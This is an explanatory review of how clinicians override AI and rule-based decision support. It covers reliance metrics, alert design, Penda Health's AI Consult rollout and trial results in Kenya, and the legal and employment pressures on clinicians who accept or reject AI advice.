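# When Clinicians Can Override AI: Overreliance, Training, and Patients' Trust and Withdrawal

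## What an override is and how reliance on AI is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. Some of it applies fixed rules, such as a warning whenever two specific drugs appear in the same prescription. Other software uses artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning models that have learned from earlier cases to read a scan, estimate a risk or propose a diagnosis. Where the software only advises, the clinician can override it by deciding not to follow some or all of a recommendation.

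Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers and policymakers in high-stakes fields such as healthcare have often wanted a person who can override the software as a last defence against its failures. This defence works only if the clinician rejects wrong advice and accepts correct advice, and the model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether she does. For that reason, Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of diagnostic AI, that evaluations should assess the clinician and the system working together.

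### One consultation, from data to record

In an invented case, a seventy-year-old man comes to a clinic with palpitations. A nurse records an electrocardiogram (ECG), and the AI software receives the tracing along with his age, diagnoses and current drugs. The software classifies the tracing as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and recommends starting an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. The doctor looks at the tracing, examines him and decides whether to start the drug. The medical record then shows whether she ordered it.

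An override happens when the doctor is deciding whether to follow the AI's advice. She may reject its reading of the tracing, accept the reading but withhold the anticoagulant because the patient had a bleeding ulcer last month, or wait until a cardiologist has seen the tracing. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, cite earlier work in which intensive care clinicians accepted some parts of AI treatment advice, rejected others or delayed, a pattern known as negotiation. A study that lets participants choose only "accept" or "reject" cannot record partial acceptance or delay. If the doctor notices that the software has the wrong age and corrects it, that is not an override, because she has changed the input. It is also not an override if she recommends the anticoagulant and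 the patient declines it, because she has followed the advice and he has refused a treatment.

She may get a second chance to override when she enters the order, because prescribing software may check the new drug against his other medicines and show an alert. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues built a simulated system of this kind for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), where the user could either remove the medicine or keep it and give a reason. An alert that the clinician can dismiss is a soft stop. A hard stop blocks the action until someone else approves it or the order changes. Whether she has an override right, meaning the authority to override without asking permission or being punished, depends on her employer and the law, not on which kind of stop the software uses.

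Whether an override is recorded depends on the software. If it logs only dismissed alerts, it will not record an override when a doctor reads a risk score on the screen and ignores it.

### Names for the errors

Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. For example, the software reads atrial fibrillation on an ECG that shows a normal rhythm with some interference, and the doctor starts an anticoagulant. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right, as when the doctor dismisses a correct reading of atrial fibrillation as interference and the patient goes home without protection against a stroke.

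Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over contradictory evidence or one's own judgment. For example, a doctor reading an ECG notices regular small waves that are evidence against atrial fibrillation, but accepts the software's label of atrial fibrillation anyway. Automation bias is a possible explanation for a mistake, whereas overreliance only means that someone followed wrong advice. If the doctor would have misread the same ECG without the software, accepting the wrong label still counts as overreliance, but it doesn't show that the software influenced her.

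A commission error is acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious diseases consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted false computer readings of atrial fibrillation, and some patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks atrial fibrillation after the software labels the heart tracing normal.

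The terms "omission error" and "commission error" can mislead because they describe how the clinician responded to the software, not what the patient received. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students written scenarios with a list of medicines to prescribe. In some scenarios, the software failed to flag a dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous medicine and a commission error if they believed the false alert, even though the patient then went without a drug.

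Omission errors are also harder to attribute to the software, because people miss things without it too. In the scenarios without decision support, the students overlooked the planted prescribing error about half the time, so Lyell and colleagues looked for automation bias as an increase above that rate. Attribution is even harder in live care, because when no alert appears, the clinician has nothing to dismiss and the override log has no entry for the case.

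### Four outcomes and the arithmetic of overriding

When the software does give a recommendation, it is right or wrong, and the clinician follows it or overrides it. The table shows these four outcomes for an invented set of 100 recommendations. Each case has only two possible answers, such as atrial fibrillation or no atrial fibrillation, so a clinician who rejects a wrong answer arrives at the right one.

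| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | 85 (right decision) | 5 (wrong decision: underreliance) | 90 |
| **Advice is wrong** | 5 (wrong decision: overreliance) | 5 (right decision) | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Overreliance is 5 out of 10, or 50%, because it was possible only on the ten wrong recommendations. Underreliance is 5 out of 90, or about 6%. The override rate is 10%. Final accuracy is 85 plus 5, or 90%, the same as the AI's accuracy alone.

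Although accuracy is the same, different patients now receive wrong decisions. The clinician corrected the software's wrong advice for five patients but replaced its correct advice with a wrong decision for five others. These changes cancel out in the accuracy figure, but their clinical effects may be far from equal, since a missed stroke risk and a needless anticoagulant do different kinds of harm.

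The general rule follows from two identities that Schoeffer and colleagues set out. Final accuracy is the share of all cases in which the clinician follows right advice plus the share in which she overrides wrong advice. The accuracy of the AI alone is the share in which she follows right advice plus the share in which she overrides right advice, because in those last cases the AI had the answer. Subtract the second from the first, and the gain is simply correct overrides minus mistaken ones. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong, a the share of wrong advice that the clinician overrides, and b the share of right advice that she overrides. Then:

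accuracy gained over the AI alone = w × a − (1 − w) × b

In the example this is 0.10 × 5/10 − 0.90 × 5/90, which is zero.

If the same clinician becomes more sceptical, she might override 20 recommendations instead of 10, catching 7 of the 10 wrong ones but also rejecting 13 of the 90 right ones. Overreliance falls from 50% to 30%, but the gain is 0.07 − 0.13, or minus 6 percentage points, and final accuracy drops to 84%.

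Overriding an AI improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are correct. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinician must be more than nine times as likely to reject a given wrong recommendation as a given right one. If it is right 70% of the time, a ratio just over 2.3 is enough. Schoeffer and colleagues use the same arithmetic to derive a ceiling on overrides. A clinician who overrides more than 20% of a 90%-accurate system's advice must end up less accurate than the system, however good her judgment, because only 10% of the advice is wrong and so fewer than half of her overrides can be correct. For a 70%-accurate system, the ceiling is 60%.

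When a case has more than two possible answers, a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one, so *a* in the formula should then count only the overrides that reach the right answer.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a clinician overrides 10% of its recommendations, the clinician's final accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. The range can be much wider when wrong advice and overrides are both more common. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, so their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

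For the same reason, some definitions of overreliance miss errors. Schoeffer and colleagues also use the word for an overall rate, so that people over-rely if they follow a larger share of the advice than is correct, and under-rely if they follow a smaller share. The clinician in the table follows 90 recommendations from an AI that is right 90 times, so by this definition she neither over-relies nor under-relies, even though she makes ten wrong decisions.

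Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measured how well people tell right AI advice from wrong. Thirteen reported a rate of overreliance and eight a rate of underreliance. If a study measures only overreliance, a warning label or training course can appear to help when it only makes people reject more advice, right or wrong, as the sceptical clinician did. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to right and wrong AI output separately, which seems the minimum.

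The timing of the advice also affects how reliance can be measured. In a one-step study, participants see the AI's recommendation with the case and decide once. In a two-step study, they give an answer, then see the advice and may revise. Most of the papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis used two steps, because a first answer shows what the advice changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance from a case in which the person already agreed with the AI. Two-step studies are less realistic, however, because many decisions at work include no independent first answer. People may also cling to an answer once they have given it.

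The choice of method can greatly change the measured rate of reliance. Suppose the clinician in the table had written down her own answer before seeing each recommendation. In three of the ten cases with wrong advice, she had already made the same mistake and kept her answer. In the other seven, she started with the right answer but abandoned it in two of them.

- Over all wrong advice, her overreliance is 5 in 10, or 50%.
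- *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a set of experiments on trust and AI advice, counts only the cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's. That gives 2 in 7, or 29%.
- Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, count "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a right first judgment, and divide by all AI-assisted decisions. That gives 2 in 100.

The rate of about 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among 28 pathology experts leaves out mistakes that the experts would have made anyway, so it comes closer to measuring automation bias proper. But its denominator includes every case in which the AI was right, so it does not mean that the experts followed 7% of the wrong advice.

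When the answer is a quantity, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from her first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the AI's. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate on view. A pathologist who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. To classify estimates as right or wrong, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25%, the percentage of tumour cells that one form of DNA sequencing requires. If the true figure is 22%, her move to 30% crosses the cut-off and turns a right judgment into a wrong one.

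All of these fractions require someone to know which advice was wrong. Experimenters can plant the errors, but in live care a reviewer has to go back to the notes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* did this for 382 drug alerts and rated the relevance of each alert separately from the physician's response. Without the relevance rating, a high override rate can't be interpreted, because dismissing an irrelevant alert is good practice.

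### Trust and acceptance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does with its advice. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A doctor may doubt a recommendation but follow it because she has no time to check it. She may also trust the software but override it because the patient has just told her something the software never received.

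Choudhury and colleagues measured clinicians' opinions of AI advice separately from their decisions to accept it. In their vignette study, participants responded to written cases instead of treating real patients. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations and rated, on a seven-point scale, their trust in each one, its transparency and their likelihood of acting on it. Wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower than right ones, yet participants accepted half of the wrong ones. The ratings alone would have suggested that these clinicians could tell good advice from bad. The figures are averages from a small sample, though, and do not show that any one participant recognised an error and accepted it anyway.

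Researchers also need to code missing decisions carefully, because a clinician who runs out of time has not overridden the AI. In one study, half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and 50 of their decisions went unrecorded. The researchers counted these as rejections, which put the share of correct advice rejected at 16.5%, compared with 13.2% when the missing decisions are excluded.

### Ways a patient can withdraw

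A similar gap between what people say and what they do affects research on patients. Patient withdrawal can mean avoiding care (never booking the appointment), refusing it (declining a scan or treatment), interrupting it (stopping for some months and coming back) or leaving it (changing clinics or giving up care altogether). A patient may also refuse the AI but keep the doctor by asking for a reading without the software.

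Patients who say in a survey that they would change doctors if theirs used AI are stating an intention, not reporting that they have left. Participants who leave a trial can go on seeing the same clinician. Loss to follow-up means only that researchers failed to reach a participant for a later measurement. The participant may have moved house or ignored a questionnaire while their care stayed the same.

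## How override is built into clinical software and used in live care

A clinician who disagrees with her software may be free to ignore it, or she may have to click past a warning, give a reason, or phone a colleague before her order goes through. The software's designers decide this in advance. Extra steps make her less likely to miss good advice, but each one takes consulting time and may delay a treatment the patient needs.

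### Passive advice and soft stops

Passive advice sits on the screen or behind a button and needs no response. Clinicians can ignore it without losing time, and the main risk is that nobody looks at it. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, had this problem with the first version of AI Consult, a tool it introduced in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get comments on a consultation from a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that generates text. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they used the tool in 56,050 of 258,106 consultations (21.7%) over the next eight months, with the share rising from 4% to 47%. The paper also warns that overconfident clinicians will tend not to use a tool that gives advice only on request.

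A soft stop interrupts a clinician whether or not she wants help. Dismissing one alert takes only a moment, but the time adds up. Long before LLMs, prescribing software used rule-based soft stops to warn about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues studied 157,483 of these alerts from about two million outpatient medication orders. Prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 53%, according to HealthExec's *Study*, a trade-press report. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides (also 53%) appropriate, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. At those rates, out of every 100 alerts, prescribers would have heeded 47, overridden 28 with good reason and overridden 25 that they should have heeded.

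The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Prescribers overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. The developers could have cut back the allergy alerts with little loss. But most prescribers who overrode a kidney alert were ignoring a warning they needed, and showing fewer of those alerts would have made that worse.

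Some medication alerts are rarely useful. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covers a hospital where software raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers examined 382 alerts and found only 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure describes some of the worst alerts and not the whole system. Clinicians grow tired of irrelevant alerts and start to dismiss useful ones too. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) describe this alert fatigue and cite override rates as high as 90% in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report on patient-centred clinical decision support (PC CDS) for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

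### Hard stops and second review

A hard stop prevents clinicians from dismissing an alert by reflex. In 2006 and 2007, a trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians in Philadelphia tested what the researchers called a nearly hard stop. It applied to orders that combined warfarin, an anticoagulant, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that is hazardous to take with it. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, prescribers in the hard-stop group had to phone the pharmacy before they could continue, while the control group saw an ordinary pop-up that they could easily override. The call gave a pharmacist the chance to review and question the order.

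The researchers counted a response as desirable if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine, the university health system behind the trial, reported 342 alerts. Prescribers gave the desirable response to 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. Having to phone discouraged many prescribers but not all, since they reordered within ten minutes in the other 43% of hard-stop cases.

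After six months, the university's institutional review board, which protects research participants, ended the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had received one of the drugs late. Penn Medicine stated that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes the researcher Brian Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". The four delays came from fewer than 342 hard-stop alerts, a rate of more than one in a hundred.

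The trial also counted every abandoned order as a success, which assumed that the alert was always right, though a few patients needed both drugs at once. A hard stop prevents correct overrides along with mistaken ones, so it suits warnings that are almost always right and treatments that can wait for a phone call. An AI that is right 90% of the time when it flags an order is not accurate enough for a hard stop, because one in ten of the orders it blocked should have gone through. A second review also takes up two people's time and works only if somebody is free to answer the phone.

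### Reasons for overriding

Requiring a reason for an override slows the clinician but doesn't block her. Systems may offer a list of coded reasons, a free-text box, or both. A coded reason takes one click and is easy to count, but a clinician in a hurry can click any item on the list to clear the screen. Free text can record reasons the list leaves out, but the clinician has to type it during a consultation and someone has to read it later.

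Boxwala and colleagues gathered 150 override reasons from six organisations that run or sell decision support, found more in 30 published articles, and sorted them into six domains. For each domain, the table gives a reason from a working system and a possible override for the invented seventy-year-old with atrial fibrillation, for whom the software recommended an anticoagulant.

| Domain | Reason in a working system | The man with atrial fibrillation |
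|---|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | "Received at outside facility" | Another hospital has already started him on an anticoagulant |
| It arrives at the wrong time or reaches the wrong person | "I have not yet seen the patient" | The alert appears before the doctor has examined him |
| The clinician disputes the evidence | "Physician objection to guidelines" | A cardiologist has advised against treatment |
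| The clinician is worried about the outcome | "Potential side effects" | She expects the drug to do him more harm than good |
| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | "Not convinced of screening importance" | He does not want another daily medicine |
| It is not convenient or feasible | "Logistical concerns" | He cannot afford the drug |

Sorting override reasons this way can help a developer decide what to fix. If most overrides fall in the first domain, the software may be missing records from other hospitals. If most fall in the second, the alert may need to appear later or go to a different staff member.

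The scheme fits AI less well because its reasons came mostly from alerts that apply a known rule, often to drugs. No domain is meant for a doctor who rejects an ECG reading because she sees that the software has misread the tracing. She might choose "Clinical info/calculation incorrect", which belongs to the first domain, or record that she disagrees with the recommendation, which belongs to the third. A hospital looking for its AI's mistakes would have to search both. The man's recent bleeding ulcer is just as hard to place, since it is both a contraindication (first domain) and a worry about the outcome (fourth). If two hospitals file it differently, their figures can't be compared, and comparing institutions is one of the main uses Boxwala and colleagues intended.

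A patient's refusal is not an override, but the log may show it as a dismissed alert with the reason "Patient refused". Refusals can therefore raise the recorded override rate even when clinicians agree with every recommendation. Most of the systems that Boxwala and colleagues examined did not indicate why the patient refused. The scheme has a category for unexplained refusals but keeps it separate from the six domains to discourage its use.

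An override may be inappropriate even when the clinician records a reason for it. In Nanji's outpatient study, prescribers could cite coded reasons when they overrode alerts, but reviewers judged about half of the overrides inappropriate. Someone has to compare the log with the patient's notes to identify these overrides, and the developer then has to change the software.

### How AI Consult works

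Penda Health did much of this checking as it rebuilt AI Consult. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. They work for Penda, the Nairobi county government and OpenAI, which made the model the tool uses and paid for the study. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training and a supervised internship.

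The officer no longer has to ask for advice. Each time she completes a field in the patient's electronic record (main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another, the record system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. It also sends standing instructions, which include a summary of clinical guidelines, details of how Penda works and examples of each alert level. The model returns a colour, a rationale and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.

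- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or leave alone.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. She must view and acknowledge it before she continues, but she may then leave her decision as it was.

In AI Consult, the yellow bell is passive advice and the red pop-up is a soft stop. There is no hard stop, and the officer makes every final decision.

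Penda reached this design by trial and error. In early tests the model ran only when the officer sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then she had often explained the plan to the patient, and retracting it was awkward. Officers also got stuck in a loop, because acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check on a section they hadn't finished writing, which could set off another red alert. The first version of the display showed nothing when the model found no problems, so officers waited in case a warning was coming. They stopped waiting once the display showed a green tick instead.

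The hardest choice was how serious a problem had to be to trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered one because a diagnosis without them is unsafe. The model also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history. Penda's staff didn't think these alerts were unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed officers' note-taking too drastically, so the staff relaxed the threshold.

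Officers could rate each response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rated 12.5% of 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. About 13% of ratings were thumbs down in the first two weeks, while Penda was still rewriting the instructions, compared with 4% to 7% later. Ratings can help a developer find bad advice, but they don't measure whether clinicians act on good advice. Users of the first version also gave almost entirely positive feedback, yet Penda's notes from that period describe many cases in which clinicians ignored correct advice.

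### How Penda got officers to act on red alerts

To see whether officers acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that the last check on at least one part of the record still came back red. If an officer changes a prescription after a red alert, the model checks the record again and usually returns yellow or green. If she acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit is left in red.

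Penda also needed to know how often a visit would end in red if nobody saw the alerts. It couldn't learn this from an ordinary override log, which has no comparison group. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, it gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, or 57 clinicians in total. For the other 49, the tool ran in "shadow mode": the model checked the same fields and the system stored the results, but the clinicians didn't see them.

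In the first month, both groups left about 35% to 40% of visits in red, so showing officers the alerts had changed little. Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally sound. Some officers weren't seeing them in time, because the software had slowed down under the load or because they wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Red alerts also did not always appear at that stage. That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements, so it could not establish whether the officer had seen the alerts.

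From March, Penda pressed officers to use the tool more. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached them weekly, managers asked them to write notes during the visit, and each officer was shown their left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. The left-in-red rate fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the shadow group. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. The least responsive tenth of officers improved at first but got worse again towards the end.

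A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period from March, the AI group also made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the shadow group, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. In the first month the reductions had been 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. Coaching probably explains part of the later improvement, but Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, and the two effects can't be separated in this study. The ratings were rough, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance.

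The extra attention made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the shadow group. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so if the average visit lengthened by as much as the median, AI Consult would take up more than 50 hours of officers' time every day.

Like the override rate, the left-in-red rate counts justified refusals as failures, and these worsened an officer's score and lowered their rank. Where the diagnosis was still red at the end of a visit, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of cases, so more than half of these visits had no serious diagnostic error. Where the treatment was still red, they found a treatment error in 68%. Penda presented the scores as encouragement, but managers who push such a rate towards zero risk teaching officers to accept even wrong advice.

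### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began in the same network four days after the rollout ended. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the design or analysis, and two authors hold stock options in Penda. Officers could accept, change or ignore the advice, and the trial added no incentives to follow it.

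The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

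The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted ratio pointed towards a lower rate, probably because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group's patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Within-clinic estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics.

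Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. They recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths and linked none of them to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Some of this gain may reflect better note-writing rather than better care, because AI Consult raises an alert when a note is incomplete and officers could copy its suggestions into the record. The trial found no difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or in how officers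 diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

A few features of the trial may have hidden some benefit. Penda's quality was already high for the region, and officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings. Some control-group officers had very probably used AI Consult during the rollout that had just ended. If they learned from it, as the fall in first-check red alerts suggests, the two groups would have been more alike. Officers in the AI group may also have ignored much of the advice.

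### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's physicians checked this last possibility by reviewing 1,000 red alerts. They rated the model's advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a total of 91.8%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of these decisions clinically unjustified.

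A flow diagram in the trial report shows how officers responded to each kind of advice:

| Physicians' rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **All advice** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |
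| *Officer's decision justified* | *180* | *86* | *18* | *284* |

Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they fully followed about the same share of each, 21% of the unsafe advice and 20% of the safe advice. The percentages are rough because there were only 42 unsafe outputs. Officers partly followed 16 of these, and the harm would depend on which part they used.

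Overreliance and underreliance occurred at similar rates if only full acceptance and full rejection count. Officers fully accepted 9 of 42 unsafe outputs and fully rejected 206 of 918 safe ones. The argument that underreliance was the bigger problem rests on the number of patients involved, because unsafe advice was rare. Officers followed unsafe advice, even in part, in at most 25 of the 1,000 alerts, but they followed safe advice only partly or not at all in 738 cases. The physicians considered 104 partial or complete rejections justified across all the advice. Even if all 104 involved safe advice, that leaves 634 cases in which officers held back from safe advice without good reason.

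The physicians judged only 18 of the 232 outright rejections (about 8%) justified. More than half would have to be correct for overriding to improve on the AI's accuracy. Training officers to be more sceptical would have addressed overreliance, the rarer problem, and probably made unjustified rejections even more common.

Officers would have had good reasons for some of the decisions that the physicians called "unjustified." The physicians had not treated the patients, and the log doesn't record why an officer left a red alert standing, because she only has to acknowledge it. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything, and another asked Penda to include the drugs that are available locally. Under the AHRQ scheme, the first complaint would count as advice that does not apply to the patient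 and the second as advice that is not feasible. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without making much difference to the patient. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that uneven use of the tool may have weakened its effect on treatment failure. The 1,000 alerts are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with advice that mostly improved the notes and would have changed few patients' recovery within two weeks even if officers had followed all of it.

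The figures cover only red alerts, which appear when the model finds a serious fault in what the officer has just entered. Following one fully usually means changing her own work, and people may respond differently to advice they see before they have made up their minds. Penda's instructions reserved red for problems that were especially likely or especially serious, and yellow for a middle range in which the model's objection was more open to doubt, so the proportion of sound advice may be lower than 91.8% for yellow alerts.

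Green ticks matter most for overreliance, because an officer who stops checking when she sees one may make an omission error. A review of red alerts leaves them out. In the 2025 study, the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last check on treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the last check on the diagnosis was green. Penda's safety reports from the same period include a patient in the first three months of pregnancy who received a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and another patient whose officer missed a positive test for a stomach infection. AI Consult did not suggest a safer course in either case.

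## Who may override: law, employers and liability

Clinical officers at Penda could leave a red alert unresolved with one click, but Penda was tracking how often they did so. A dismiss button only makes an override possible in the software. To have a usable right to override, a clinician must also have the authority to make the decision, enough time to make it, and no reason to expect punishment afterwards.

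Clinicians may have a working override button but lack the authority, time or protection to use it. A nurse may be able to clear a sepsis warning from her screen although hospital policy lets only a physician stop the treatment that follows. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may have the authority to reject a recommendation but no time to read the notes she needs to decide whether she should. A third clinician may have both the authority and the time but still comply because her manager brought up her last two overrides at her annual review. Azra Bihorac makes a similar point about legislation in *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). A law can name the clinician as the person who decides without settling what happens when she resists a system that her institution has bought and wants everyone to use.

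### What nurses and employers report

Much of the public argument about this pressure comes from California, where nurses campaigned in 2026 for two bills on AI in healthcare, AB 1979 and AB 2575. Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that nurses had described bosses who expected them to follow the AI's output. She called this a "double bind" in which nurses are blamed if they follow bad advice and face retaliation if they reject it. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, claimed in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that corporations want machines to overrule nurses and want nurses to keep quiet about it. Members of her union picketed Kaiser Permanente hospitals over the health system's use of AI, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

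In World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language news report, a Kaiser spokeswoman replied in writing that clinicians make the care decisions and that AI supports their judgment without replacing it. She did not answer questions about a complaint that another union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, had filed with state and federal authorities in July. That union alleges that an algorithm recommended levels of care for people seeking mental health treatment without oversight by a licensed clinician. Even if true, the allegation would not show that Kaiser punished a clinician for disagreeing with the algorithm.

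None of these accounts identifies a clinician an employer disciplined for overriding AI. Ortega was passing on what workers had told her, and Reding was urging the governor to sign a bill. Staff who suffered retaliation may have good reasons not to speak publicly, so the lack of named cases doesn't show that retaliation never happens. But the campaign did not establish how often it happens. One emergency physician at Kaiser, who spoke to Capitol Weekly anonymously because of the company's media policy, often wanted to delete much of what an AI tool suggested about diagnosis and treatment, and mentioned no pressure to keep it.

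There is better evidence that algorithms give advice clinicians should reject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *AB 2575* (2026), describes a 2007 calculator that estimated whether a woman could safely give birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean. A 2017 study found that it predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Latino patients than for similar white women, and doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. In another case, a hospital tested a model that recommended treating pneumonia patients with asthma as outpatients. These patients had survived more often in the data only because hospitals gave them extra care.

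### Blame for following and for overriding

Fear of a lawsuit can influence a clinician even if her employer doesn't interfere. In a negligence case, the court asks whether she gave the care a reasonably careful practitioner would have given. Suppose the software wrongly reads atrial fibrillation on the seventy-year-old man's ECG, the doctor starts an anticoagulant, and he has a serious bleed. His lawyer can argue that she should have checked the tracing. If the reading is right but she dismisses it and he has a stroke, the lawyer can argue that she ignored a warning, and the software's log may help to prove it.

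Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists are blamed more for rejecting a correct AI finding than for agreeing with an AI that is wrong. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked people to judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist whose AI had also missed it fared about as well as one who had used no AI, so agreeing with the software gave little protection.

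Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) tested how mock jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, jurors were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice than towards one who rejected it. They showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care.

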